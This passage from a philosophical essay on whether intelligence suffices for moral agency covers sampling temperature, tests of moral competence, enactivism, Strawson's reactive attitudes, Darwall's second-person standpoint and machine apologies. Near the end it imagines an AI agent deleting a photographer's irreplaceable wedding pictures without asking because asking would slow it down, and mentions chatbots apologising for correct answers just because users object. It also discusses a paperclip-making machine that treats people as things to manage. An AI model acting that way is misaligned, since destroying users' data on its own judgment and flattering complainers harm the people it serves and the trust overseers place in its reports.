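P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "I will ... my promise" and the only options are "keep", with a score of 1, and "break", with a score of 0. The probability of "keep" is about 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1, and 62% at 2. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities. Keshet says that the draw adds unpredictability but not authorship.

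He is right about the draw. If a man rolled a die to decide whether to keep his promise, the die would not make the decision any more his own. But the draw isn't essential to the models, since an operator can have the program always take the word with the highest score and leave almost everything else the same. As with the beads in Menace, anything that deserves to be called choice must lie in how the model scores the options. If the text before the sentence explains that keeping the promise would mean leaving a child to drown, "break" may get the higher score.

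Keshet argues that a model's weights reflect statistical patterns, not reasons, and that models which write out their reasoning first only produce more text in the same way. Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a statistical mechanism could amount to recognising a reason, just as a network of neurons does in a person. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This doesn't fully answer functionalists, who also care about how the system is organised inside.

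His account of training is also incomplete. He says models learn by predicting the next token in human text and do no sampling while they learn, but that describes only the first stage. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and the score for each answer changes how it responds in future. This is a kind of practice, though much of it involves tasks such as programming, and a high score need not mean that the answer left anyone better off.

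Véliz wrote in 2021 that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. That was true of the systems she discussed, such as those that pick out poor people as customers for low-quality colleges. Today's language models often change their answer when someone gives them a reason, so it is no longer obvious how they differ from a person who changes his mind. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, also denies that existing AI systems are moral agents. She argues that they have no mental states and only minimal moral competence, and does not base her case on their lacking consciousness. Researchers can test the claim about moral competence.

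### Testing moral competence

It is easier to test whether a model gives acceptable answers than whether it gives them for good reasons. A student who has memorised last year's exam can get full marks without understanding the subject, and language models have likewise been trained on most of the published moral dilemmas and commentary on them. In a 2026 road-map in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving suitable answers) from moral competence (giving them based on morally relevant considerations). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also discusses their "facsimile problem", the risk that a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

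UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of Joshua May's university, describes the tests proposed in a paper he co-wrote. Researchers should write dilemmas that aren't in the models' training data, and ask each question in several formats. In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply. Researchers should also change one detail at a time, including details that matter morally, such as whether a man lies to his wife to hide an affair or a surprise party, and details that don't, such as whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday.

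Suppose a model approves of the lie about the affair in 20% of trials and the lie about the party in 90%. We would expect that difference from a competent judge. But if moving the affair from Monday to Tuesday raised approval from 20% to 50%, the model would be responding to something irrelevant, and its good answers about the party would be less impressive. A fair test needs to change both relevant and irrelevant details, because a model that approved of every lie would correctly ignore the day of the week but would also ignore the affair.

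Most existing tests do less than this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that they mostly check whether a model's verdicts agree with people's. Some also assess the model's explanations, but *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, reports that Snoswell and colleagues found these assessments don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. A model could pass by reaching its verdict one way and then writing a plausible justification for it, as people sometimes do.

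In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the reasoning itself by scoring whether models identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them sensibly, linked them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgement and noticed when they needed more information. On the standard short dilemmas, models generally did better than people with no training in ethics. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did worse than those people. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* also reports this result.

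This resembles the mistake of Aristotle's dieter, who knows that light meat is healthy but can't tell which meats are light. In a standard dilemma, the facts that matter have already been picked out, but in ordinary life a person has to notice them. The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, though, and better ones may do the task easily. The people who did better had both feelings and practice, so the result doesn't show which helped them.

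For some purposes, good answers may be enough. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes ten criteria for deciding whether a model behaves well enough to use in morally sensitive work, such as running a driverless bus, and assumes that the model is not a moral agent. That is sensible for a bus company if the tests cover the situations the bus will meet. May and his colleagues think that evidence of competence would be the best guide to how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. May doubts that current models are competent but thinks that future ones might be. Passing such tests would be good evidence that a model has three of Semler's capacities: moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons and understanding. It wouldn't persuade Véliz that the model is a moral agent, because a moral zombie would pass the same tests.

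## The claim that morality is a quality of interaction

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a moral agent must be able to feel, but they both look for the answer in the capacities of a single being. Some philosophers think we should also consider how beings interact. Suppose ten people at a meeting each interrupt a junior colleague once. Each interruption is minor, but she never finishes a sentence, and she has good reason to call the meeting unfair. If moral qualities can belong to interactions in this way, we can't fully explain morality by listing one being's capacities, including its intelligence.

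The most developed version of this idea comes from *enactivism*, an approach that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Enactivists describe the mind as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, whereas many cognitive scientists describe it as something in the head that represents the world and then works out what to do. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so its surroundings always matter to it, as sugar matters to a bacterium. Enactivists call this active concern with what is good or bad for oneself *sense-making*. They think people do a far more complicated version of it when they find a room inviting or a remark insulting.

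### Two people in a corridor

In 2007, the enactivists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the term *participatory sense-making* for when two or more agents make meaning through an interaction that none of them controls alone. In one of their examples, two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor and step to the same side to let each other pass. Both then correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again, although neither wants this.

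A simple model shows how much depends on the pair. Suppose that after each failed attempt one person changes sides with probability p and the other, independently, with probability r. They get past each other only if exactly one of them changes sides:

P(pass) = p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

Two people blocking each other in a corridor who each change sides 90% of the time have only an 18% chance of passing on any attempt, so they need between five and six attempts on average. But if one of them meets somebody who changes sides only 10% of the time, the chance is 82%. Whether a habit of stepping aside helps someone therefore depends on whom she meets.

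A sceptic could point out that the model contains only two people's habits, so the interaction adds nothing of its own. De Jaegher and Di Paolo could reply that habits don't stay fixed in real encounters. People get embarrassed and start to anticipate each other, which changes p and r. As van Grunsven (2018) points out in *Enactivism, second-person engagement and personal responsibility*, a couple may keep bickering although each of them means to stop. This is a good reason to study a pair as a pair, but it doesn't make the pair a third agent with its own intentions.

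### From feeling to appraisal

Colombetti and Torrance (2009), in *Emotion and ethics*, apply this idea to morality. They start from the claim that thinking and feeling are not separate processes. If making sense of something means finding it good or bad for oneself, then all understanding, including moral understanding, involves some feeling. So does seeing other people. In an example they take from the philosopher Edith Stein, a hand resting on a table looks different from the book beside it because we immediately see the hand as something that can feel. They also cite an experiment in which pictures of happy faces, shown for 30 milliseconds, made viewers' smiling muscles more active even though the faces appeared too briefly for the viewers to notice.

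Colombetti and Torrance admit they don't know how such mimicry is related to the feeling of being connected to someone. Even if understanding always comes with a feeling, the feeling needn't be kind. A torturer who reads his victim's face accurately may feel excited. So this step doesn't show that anyone who understands other people will care about them.

The next claim is that meaning takes shape in an interaction, which has some *autonomy* because its momentum can carry the participants along. Suppose a Creationist and a Darwinist discuss their views. They may become hostile and defend fixed positions, or friendly and willing to doubt themselves. One of them may arrive with a strategy, but Colombetti and Torrance think their attitudes are more likely to develop as they talk. "You can't really believe that" could be an insult in the hostile conversation and a joke in the friendly one.

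Colombetti and Torrance think even the corridor encounter has a moral side. The two strangers are uncomfortably close, but each assumes that the other means no harm, and neither pushes. This behavior confirms the ordinary rules about how to treat strangers. If the meaning of people's actions depends partly on the interaction, so does the ethical character of their actions. Colombetti and Torrance conclude that we should appraise interactions as well as the individuals in them.

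They illustrate this with a case from a handbook for carers. Audrey, who has advanced dementia, can say only a few phrases. At one meal, a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes move from side to side in search of a face. Later that day a new, untrained carer, whom the handbook calls a punk, sits close to Audrey and gives her sips of tea. The two smile at each other the whole time, and when the carer strokes Audrey's face, Audrey nuzzles in for more.

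Most people would criticise the care assistant and praise the punk. Colombetti and Torrance call this judgement superficial. At the bad meal, they say, Audrey searches for a face while the assistant avoids her, and each behaviour reinforces the other, perhaps after many similar meals. When the punk gives Audrey her tea, her smiles help keep the exchange going, so she and the punk produce the joy together.

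Colombetti and Torrance argue that theories based on consequences, duties or virtues focus too much on the single agent, but they offer their approach as a supplement to these theories. They want us to be humbler, accepting some responsibility for what we dislike in other people's behaviour and giving others some of the credit for our own. They also suggest that all social interaction may be ethical "to its very bones", though they call this a conjecture.

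The argument supports judging interactions, but it doesn't explain what makes an interaction moral. Two robot vacuum cleaners could block each other in a corridor for just as long, and nothing moral would be going on. But a shove would hurt or insult either of the two people, and both of them know it. If that is why their encounter has a moral side, its moral quality depends on what the participants are like as well as on the pattern of their movements.

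### Three claims about interaction

The idea that morality lies in interaction could mean any of three things:

- people *become* moral agents through interaction;
- some moral qualities belong to interactions, and not only to the people in them;
- nobody *is* a moral agent outside interaction.

There is good evidence that human beings become moral agents through interaction. Van Grunsven cites the developmental psychologist Vasu Reddy, who argues that babies respond to other people's actions before they have any concept of an intention, and deliberately disrupt those actions before they are a year old. Babies typically get upset when an exchange breaks off, and they learn from how their carers restore it. But interaction isn't enough. The two patients whose brain injuries dated from infancy grew up among decent people and still reasoned about morality like ten-year-olds. And learning something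 from other people doesn't mean that we can do it only with them. Everyone learns language from others, for example, but can then use it alone to keep a diary.

Interaction can also correct adults' moral beliefs. Van Grunsven discusses the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities. Jeff McMahan, also a philosopher, had written that people with profound cognitive impairments are incapable of deep relationships. Kittay answered that one of Sesha's housemates wept after hearing that her father would die. McMahan could reply that severe impairment is less extreme than profound impairment. But Kittay has a strong case that anyone who knows such people only from descriptions will underestimate them, however well they reason.

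Colombetti and Torrance argue that some moral qualities belong to interactions. This is compatible with individual moral agency, since a marriage can be unequal and the husband can be to blame for it. We also learn little from it about who is a moral agent. Audrey contributes to both encounters, but her dementia is so advanced that nobody would hold her responsible for how they went.

If nobody is a moral agent outside interaction, a brilliant being that never dealt with anyone could not be one. The American philosopher John Dewey came close to this view when he suggested, in a remark quoted at the front of *Ethical Know-How and the Ethical World* (Heijmeskamp, 2017), that the question "Why be moral?" would never arise for a man alone in the world. That is plausible if the man has always been alone, but much less so if he has left other people behind. If a nineteenth-century lighthouse keeper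 spending the winter alone on a rock gets drunk and lets the lamp go out, he wrongs the crews who rely on it, though he has never met them.

The keeper is arguably still taking part in a social practice. Steiner and Stewart (2009) argue that social life depends on impersonal norms, which people inherit rather than invent, and the keeper accepted such a norm when he took the job. This explains why he has the duty, but it doesn't save the claim that moral agency exists only in interaction, because he can understand the norm and follow it, or fail to, while nobody else is there. If we say that he is interacting with the crews at a distance, then almost any effect of one person on another counts as an interaction.

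### The demand of another person

Colombetti and Torrance say little about what it is like to feel that one *ought* to do something for another person. In *Levinas’ Otherness*, Métais and Villalobos (2021) try to fill this gap with ideas from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Levinas thought we ordinarily live for our own enjoyment and treat the world as ours to use. But when we meet another person face to face, he thought, we can't treat them as one more thing to enjoy, because they can suffer and die. We feel a demand before we have reasoned about it, and in its most dramatic form it is the demand not to kill.

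This addition is a problem for the idea that morality emerges from interaction. If the other person's mere presence makes a demand on me, the demand exists before we have produced anything together. Métais and Villalobos therefore treat ethics as a distinct dimension of social life that can't be reduced to the dynamics between people. *Ethics of interaction*, another essay on Levinas and enactivism, goes further and argues that ethics is the foundation of interaction, not its product. *Enactive Cognition and the Other* adds that participation has limits because we can't live through another person's suffering. Someone who cares for a dying friend will always fall short to some extent, however well they get on.

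Métais and Villalobos also acknowledge a difficulty for enactivism. Enactivists explain meaning by an organism's concern with its own survival, while Levinas starts from the possible death of another person. It is not obvious how a creature that makes sense of everything in terms of its own needs comes to respond to another's needs. Gewirth had a similar problem in getting from an agent's needs to other people's rights, though he offered an argument and Levinas appeals to an experience.

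That experience is not a reliable guide. A child screaming for sweets can make his father feel a powerful demand that the father ought to resist, yet the father may feel nothing for a stranger on another continent whose need is far greater.

### Smooth but cruel

Suppose a man phones a widow every evening for a year. They laugh at the same things, he remembers her hospital appointments, and she looks forward to his calls. Then he borrows her savings and disappears. The calls were as warm and responsive as the punk's visit to Audrey, but they were part of a cruel fraud. A woman may also be entirely right to refuse to lend her brother money for gambling, even if their conversation is miserable.

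Colombetti and Torrance never claim that a smooth interaction must be a good one, and they stress that shame and antipathy connect people too. They come closest to a standard for good interaction when they remark that both people's autonomy seems to shrink at the bad meal and grow when the punk arrives. Pescador Canales and Mojica (2022), in *Making us Autonomous*, turn something like this into a principle.

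They start from the vulnerability of human beings, who need one another to stay alive and to be who they are, so anyone we deal with may change us irrevocably. They define *autonomy* as a person's ability to maintain her identity by using the possibilities her surroundings offer, which is different from independence from other people. Her identity includes her living body and the activities that make her, for example, a mother, a lawyer and a hiker. An interaction has a moral character if it could strengthen or damage this ability. Participants should at least avoid reducing their own or each other's autonomy, and ideally they should increase it. Helping an old man onto a bus is good because it lets him visit his friends.

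Pescador Canales and Mojica's duty to protect one's own autonomy is partly a response to Métais and Villalobos, who think that the self gives up its priority when it responds to another person. A daughter who nurses her father until her own health collapses may have answered every demand she felt, but by this duty's standard she has neglected herself.

They also hold that communities decide much of what caring for autonomy involves, so moral customs can differ. But they condemn slavery and female genital mutilation wherever people practise them, because both deny the victims control over their own lives.

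This principle gives the right answer about the fraudster, who leaves the widow with fewer possibilities however much she enjoyed his calls. Its answer about Compeyson is less clear, because swindling is a large part of his identity, yet nobody has a duty to help him keep it up. Pescador Canales and Mojica can say that his way of life damages other people's autonomy, and they admit that preserving one person's autonomy sometimes means reducing another's. But a duty to care for everyone's autonomy doesn't determine whose to reduce.

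A different problem arises when two burglars plan a break-in over the phone. Their conversation may expand the possibilities of both, but it is wrong because of what it will do to the victim, who isn't part of it. Pescador Canales and Mojica can explain this by the norms of the wider community, which forbid theft even when nobody is looking. That is reasonable, but it means we can't judge an interaction only by what it does to the participants.

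Their justification for the principle also has a gap. They argue that we should care for other people's autonomy because we need to belong to a community to survive and be ourselves. Gewirth's thief needs a community too, since other people make the laptop she steals. But as long as enough other people remain honest, it doesn't follow from this need that she owes the laptop's owner anything.

### Who is to blame for a bad interaction?

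If both participants produce an interaction, Audrey helped to produce her own neglect. Van Grunsven thinks that talking this way makes it possible to describe victims of rape or oppression as equal contributors to their own degradation. She also finds an inconsistency. Colombetti and Torrance say that the care assistant refuses to connect with Audrey and treats her as a "her" instead of a "you". But De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that participatory sense-making needs two autonomous participants, and that if one of them loses her autonomy, the other is dealing only with an object. So the more the assistant treats Audrey as an object, the less reason there is to call the meal something they produced together.

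Van Grunsven's criticism is slightly too strong. Colombetti and Torrance say that appraising individuals is obviously important, and that we should turn away from questions of blame "to a greater or lesser extent", a qualification that her quotation leaves out. But they say the "more considered" view is to distance ourselves from judging individuals, and they don't explain when blame would be appropriate. Van Grunsven, drawing on P. F. Strawson's work on resentment, is right that this depends on the case. The assistant has an excuse if she is close to collapse because the home keeps giving her double shifts, but not merely because an interaction involves two people.

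Colombetti and Torrance could accept this without giving up their main idea. Floridi and Sanders argued that something can be the source of a harm without being responsible for it. Audrey's searching eyes may make the assistant uncomfortable and so contribute to what goes wrong. But Audrey can't understand or prevent this, while the assistant probably can.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same act. When two men rob a bank together, each is guilty of the whole robbery. *Enacting Ought* (2022), which applies enactivism to racial conflict in the United States, holds that responsibility in interactions "is not singular". This could mean that more people are responsible than we thought, without making anyone less responsible.

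Gergen, in *From Moral Autonomy to Relational Responsibility*, is more hostile to individual blame. He thinks blaming an individual terrorist oversimplifies what happened, because it ignores the terrorist's religious traditions and the larger culture that threatens those traditions. He expects more from dialogue between the opposing groups than from imprisoning their members. Dialogue may well prevent more attacks than imprisonment does. But most people who share a terrorist's traditions never attack anyone, so the traditions can't fully explain why the terrorist did.

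### An intelligent being with nothing at stake

Enactivists hold that only a being that could fail to keep itself going can make sense of anything. Di Paolo also co-wrote the account of agency on which sugar is good for a bacterium but winning is not good for Menace. On this view, a being that couldn't die or lose anything would have no perspective of its own, however many problems it could solve. It couldn't engage in participatory sense-making, and a person who dealt with it would be using a tool. Intelligence would therefore not be sufficient for moral agency, and a superintelligent machine that needed nothing would be further from moral agency than a rat is.

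But vulnerability is a better explanation of what makes a being a moral patient than of what makes it a moral agent. Something with nothing to lose might still be able to injure us, even though we can't injure it. Suppose that an immortal being, which nothing can hurt, knows that people need air and removes it from a crowded room to see what will happen. Only the people in the room can be hurt, but the being's conduct still seems wrong if it knew what it was doing and could have refrained. Levinas's view supports this, since for him the moral demand comes from the other person's mortality, not one's own.

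An enactivist could reply that the immortal being doesn't really understand what air means to people. This reply resembles Véliz's claim about feeling and harm, and it faces the same difficulty, because the being might explain suffocation better than any of its victims could.

A more promising argument would be that moral interaction must be able to change both sides. If the people in the room beg for air and nothing they say could make any difference, they are not interacting with the being in any morally relevant sense. But this requires only that the being can respond to them, not that it can die. An immortal being could listen, accept their need as a reason to stop, and let the air back in. Mortality doesn't guarantee such a response, since human murderers have often ignored their victims' pleas.

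## Moral agency as being answerable to others

When the people in the airless room beg the immortal being to let them breathe, they treat it as something that can answer them. Some philosophers think moral agency consists in being a participant in exchanges like this, where people make demands on one another, blame those who ignore the demands, accept excuses and apologise. Enactivists also start from relations between people, but they mainly study how an interaction unfolds, whereas these philosophers ask who owes whom an answer.

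### Resentment and excuses

P. F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much when he was trying to help you as when he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. We care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us and expect some goodwill from them. Strawson calls our responses to the attitudes people show *reactive attitudes*. They include resentment or gratitude over how others treat us, indignation at how they treat someone else, and guilt about our own conduct.

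Strawson was trying to settle a dispute about determinism. One side feared that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. The other side replied that blame would still be useful for controlling behaviour. Strawson thought this reply left out something vital, since we don't resent people in order to improve them. To account for what was missing, he looked at when people stop feeling resentment.

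Sometimes they stop because of an *excuse*, such as "he didn't realise" or "someone pushed him". We see that the injury didn't express ill will, but we still expect goodwill from the man who caused it. At other times they stop because of what philosophers now call an *exemption*, such as "he's only a child" or "he has lost touch with reality", and we no longer expect from him what we expect from other people. "He wasn't himself" falls in between, because it exempts a person only while the strain or the hypnosis lasts.

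When we exempt someone completely, we move from what Strawson calls the participant attitude to the objective attitude. We see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We may still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but we can't resent or forgive him. In Strawson's words, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, as a tired nurse might with a patient who shouts at her. Strawson thinks no one could keep it up towards everyone, whatever they came to believe about determinism.

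A very intelligent machine might easily take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward everyone, seeing people only as things to be managed. Strawson is tempted to describe the tension between this attitude and the participant attitude, which includes resentment and gratitude, as one "between our humanity and our intelligence", though he adds that this would distort both. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would treat people's objections as signs that they might fight back, not as complaints it had to answer. Strawson would exempt from moral responsibility a person who was "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", such as guilt and the sense of obligation. By that standard, the machine would not be a moral agent either, however well it understood people.

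### Someone standing on your foot

Strawson says that reactive attitudes express a demand for goodwill, but he says little about what a demand is. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) explains demands with the example of someone standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. Anyone able to help would have the same reason to act, and he just happens to be in the best position to do so. You needn't speak to him, since a whimper might be enough.

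Alternatively, you could tell him to get off. This gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. If he accepts it, he must also accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls such reasons *second-personal*, because they exist only where one person can make a claim on another who is answerable for meeting it. In the interview *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) applies the same idea to requests, entreaties and reproaches.

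Darwall also imagines a man who takes great care never to step on anyone's foot but denies that anybody has the authority to demand this of him. His conduct may be perfect, but if he slipped and stepped on your foot, he might be annoyed at breaking his own rule without thinking he owed you an apology. A machine that followed a list of moral rules could be like this too, so its good behaviour wouldn't show that it regarded itself as answerable to anyone.

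Logical requirements are different. We shouldn't contradict what follows from things we know, but nobody has a right to complain if we do so in a diary. According to Darwall, we can demand good reasoning from each other only in special contexts, such as when we are trying to work something out together. A being could therefore reason perfectly without being answerable to anyone for its reasoning.

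Darwall defines authority, valid demands, responsibility to someone and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. He argues that premises containing none of these ideas can't establish a conclusion about any of them. If he is right, that explains why Gewirth had trouble getting from what the thief needs to what others owe her. A superintelligent being would have the same trouble if it started only from facts about what would make people better or worse off.

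Darwall can accept that the pain in your foot is relevant to your right to make the demand, but the pain can't fully explain that right. Your neighbour might gain more from your car than you do, and she still has no right to demand it.

### What a demand takes for granted

Darwall points out that when you demand that someone get off your foot, and hold him answerable for doing so, you assume he can see that he ought to, at least once you have pointed it out. It makes no sense to hold someone responsible for ignoring a reason he could never appreciate. By contrast, you can tell a man to take his medicine, and just ask him to trust you, without assuming he can understand why it is good for him.

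Darwall calls the abilities this requires *second-personal competence*. A competent person can recognise someone's authority to make a demand, comply for that reason, and hold himself responsible if he doesn't. Even someone giving an order assumes that the other person has these abilities. A sergeant who tells a private to do ten push-ups expects him to accept her authority as a reason to do them. She may remind him that she can put him in detention, but if that were his only reason to obey, she would just be threatening him.

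So an account based on relations between people also requires certain abilities of each person. Each needs enough intelligence to understand that others have a right to object, which a baby standing on your foot can't do. A horse might move when you shout, but probably because the noise is unpleasant. Fischer and Ravizza also require the ability to recognise and act on reasons, and Darwall adds that some of those reasons come from other people's authority.

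On Darwall's account, intelligence is necessary for moral agency but probably not sufficient, because it doesn't obviously supply the ability to treat other people's demands as reasons. The man who avoids feet denies that anyone has authority over him, but if he is able to accept that authority, he is as answerable as a debtor who refuses to admit his debts. The paperclip-making machine is not answerable if it can only predict people's demands.

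Darwall shows what we take for granted when we make demands, but not that every rational being has to make them. Gewirth's thief could still decline to make any, though she would have to give up resentment, which few people could do.

### Does holding people responsible make them responsible?

People might be responsible because others hold them responsible, or others might hold them responsible because they are. Strawson's remark that the whole framework of reactive attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification" can seem to favour the first view. Responsibility would then be like a currency, which is money only because people accept it as money.

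But people can be wrong about who is responsible. In 1386, a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow executed for killing a child. The whole town may have agreed that the sow was guilty, but that didn't make her a murderer. By contrast, the people who accept a currency can't all be wrong that it is money. People can also be responsible when nobody holds them responsible, like a driver who kills a cyclist and is never suspected.

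A defender of the social view could say that the driver is responsible because blaming him would be appropriate. It would be, but we still need to know why blame is appropriate for him and not for the sow, and the obvious answer is that he can understand what he did. Exemptions also depend on facts about the person. When a hostess learns that the guest who insulted her has dementia, her resentment fades because of what she has learned about him.

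Moral agency must involve more than having a place in these practices. Otherwise, people whom others shut out would have no good objection to their exclusion. In the American South before the Civil War, courts tried enslaved people for crimes but did not let them testify against white people. Darwall thinks that anyone who makes a claim on another person must presuppose that they both have a basic authority to make claims on each other. If he is right, courts that punished enslaved people as wrongdoers presupposed that they had an authority the courts refused to recognise. Enslaved people were fully able to make demands of others, which is part of what made their exclusion unjust.

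Whether someone is a moral agent depends first on their capacities, but their relationships still settle much of what they must answer for, and to whom. If you break a promise to your sister, she can forgive you, but a stranger can't forgive you on her behalf. Darwall distinguishes the victim's special authority to forgive from the authority to blame, which every member of the moral community shares.

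### Building the capacity by demanding it

Victoria McGeer (2018) argues in *Scaffolding agency* that reactive attitudes help people develop the abilities they need to be responsible. She calls her account "proleptic" because it holds that we treat someone as already having an ability that we hope to bring about.

Parents constantly hold young children answerable for what they do before the children fully understand it. A father whose four-year-old has snatched a toy tells her to say sorry. At first she only repeats the word, but in time she comes to mean it. Strawson described the same change, writing that in childhood "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances".

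McGeer thinks adults also depend on other people in this way. In her view, responsible agency includes being responsive to the expectations of others, who may see more than we do. A man may not notice that he keeps interrupting a colleague until she gets angry. If her anger can make him see the problem, he had more capacity to respond to reasons than his behaviour suggested.

Manuel Vargas also thinks that blame can be justified by the way it cultivates moral agency, but he puts more weight on circumstances. He thinks that whether someone is a responsible agent depends partly on the situation. An accountant at one firm might readily see that padding her expenses is dishonest, but fail to see it at another firm where everyone does it and calls it normal. This is plausible as psychology, though it could excuse too much. If she has moral training from elsewhere and ignores it because her colleagues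 ignore theirs, we can still blame her.

A more general worry is that justifying blame by its effects treats people as things to train. That sounds like the objective attitude, and Strawson criticised philosophers who defended blame only as a way of regulating behaviour. However, McGeer (2014) argues that Strawson's own defence of responsibility is partly consequentialist, meaning that it appeals to the effects of our practices. Strawson's text gives her some support, because he says the view he criticised would be right if modified radically enough. He insists only that our practices also express our attitudes and are not merely tools.

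McGeer can add that blame, unlike dog training, requires a person to recognise a complaint, so it can succeed only if she already can, or nearly can. This leaves a problem of fairness in the early stages, when adults blame a child before she has this ability. Most parents deal with this by keeping the blame mild, and Strawson says that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

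Other people's demands do not always develop an ability, as the two patients with prefrontal injuries from infancy show. Demands can do so only if the person already has some capacity for it.

McGeer's view explains well how people become responsible, and perhaps how they stay that way, since a ruler who hears only flattery may gradually lose the ability to notice his faults. But it doesn't follow that people are responsible merely because others treat them as if they were. Similarly, a girl may learn to swim because her teacher treats her as someone who can, but whether she can swim now depends on her own abilities.

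### Could a machine apologise?

The philosopher Anna Strasser argues that some artificial systems could become social agents. They would exchange social information with people, and both sides would affect the outcome of the interaction. She holds that social agency is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Animals can be social agents too. A dog can persuade its owner to go for a walk, but this doesn't make the dog answerable for anything.

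Strasser then supposes that some machines qualify as moral agents, at least minimally, and asks how they and people should share responsibility. When an adult and a child do something together, we hold the adult more responsible, partly because she can better foresee and control what happens. By this standard, a machine that predicts more and reacts faster than a person might deserve the larger share. Strasser imagines an automated system doing the job of a driving instructor, who takes over when a learner gets into danger.

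This comparison gives too much weight to control. Anti-lock brakes react faster than any driver, but nobody thinks they are more responsible than the driver for a crash. A driving instructor who fails to brake, unlike the brakes, can explain herself to the learner's parents and accept that they have a complaint against her. Foresight and control help us divide responsibility among those who can answer for what they do, but having them doesn't make something able to answer for what it does.

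Strasser recognises some of these difficulties. She notes that punishment can't make a machine suffer, and suggests that insurance might at least cover the damage. She adds that a machine may seem like a social agent only during an interaction, and become a tool again when someone switches it off.

An AI agent tidying a photographer's computer might delete the only pictures of a wedding and then write, "I'm so sorry. I should have asked first." A recorded announcement at a railway station also includes the word "sorry", but at most the railway company is apologising through it. For the AI agent itself to be apologising, its words would have to do what a person's apology does. Strawson says that someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that others could properly resent the attitude he showed, and disowns that attitude for the future. Darwall adds that the person apologising makes himself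 answerable to the person he has wronged.

The agent would therefore have to distinguish valid complaints from invalid ones. Chatbots have often apologised for correct answers just because a user objected. An agent that apologises to anyone who complains isn't recognising the authority of the person with a valid complaint. The photographer could test this by accusing the agent of deleting pictures she had deleted herself. If it checked the records and disagreed, its apology for the wedding pictures would mean more.

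The agent would also need to have an attitude it could disown. If it deleted the pictures because it misread a folder name, it has an ordinary excuse. If it noticed that they might be irreplaceable and deleted them anyway because asking would have slowed it down, that looks more like indifference. But a stone is also indifferent, in a sense, and nobody resents it for that. Resenting the agent's indifference would make sense only if the agent could have treated the photographer's interests as a reason to stop.

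Finally, the apology would have to change what the agent did next. If the agent began its next job unchanged, it would not have disowned anything. If its developer retrained it, the developer would deserve most of the credit. Strawson allows that it can be enough to disown an attitude for the immediate future, so a man with a failing memory can apologise sincerely even if he will forget by morning. But if he knows he will forget, we would expect him to write a note. An AI agent could also write a note, and check it before deleting anyone else's files.

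Himma and Véliz would say that none of this counts without feeling. Strawson doesn't think that people always feel remorse when they accept blame, although he was writing about people who can feel it. An agent that met these conditions but felt nothing could still explain itself and do better in future, though the photographer might think its apology was a poor one because the agent felt no pain in making it.

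### Moral patients and moral agents

The best-known relational approach to machines is mainly about moral patients. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, reject what they call the "properties approach", which reasons as follows:

1. Having a property, such as sentience, is sufficient for a certain moral status.
2. This being has that property.
3. So this being has that moral status.

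Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that the moral status of an animal or a robot depends on its relationships with us. They think we meet it in some social setting, respond to it as someone or as something, and only then credit it with the properties that would justify our response. They also point out that it is hard to know which properties matter, or whether a particular machine has them.

Critics such as Vincent Müller worry that this makes moral status relative to each society. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that a status a community establishes is a social fact, which individuals can't change at will. But the authority of slaveholders was also a social fact. To say what was wrong with it, we need to point to something about the enslaved people that their society ignored. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the relational view still depends on properties because they affect how we relate to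 things. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties matter, but only as they appear to us within our relationships.

If we extended the approach to moral agents, a machine would be answerable because we treated it as answerable. This is harder to believe than the claim about moral patients, because a moral patient needn't do anything. A daughter can look after her unconscious father even though he will never respond, but if she blames him for something, she is asking him for a response he can't give.

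People who wrongly treat a robot as a moral patient may also waste kindness on it, whereas wrongly treating it as a moral agent may let the company that built it escape blame. If the robot could suffer but couldn't understand what it had done, punishing it would repeat the mistake of the court in Falaise.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do have a point that applies to agents. We expect things of strangers before we examine them, and revise those expectations if they turn out to be unable to meet them. Gunkel objects to ruling out in advance that machines might have social responsibilities, and it is reasonable to think we could find out whether they do. The photographer might learn more about her AI agent by complaining to it and watching how it handled the next couple's pictures than by trying to decide beforehand what kind of thing it was.

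## Intelligence and cooperation in repeated interaction

The photographer has some influence over her AI agent's developer because she may want to use the agent again. If it deletes another couple's pictures, she can cancel her subscription, and the developer knows this. People also tend to treat each other better when they expect to meet again, whether or not they are especially clever or kind. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, which lets them measure how much cooperation depends on the players' intelligence and how much on how their interactions are structured.

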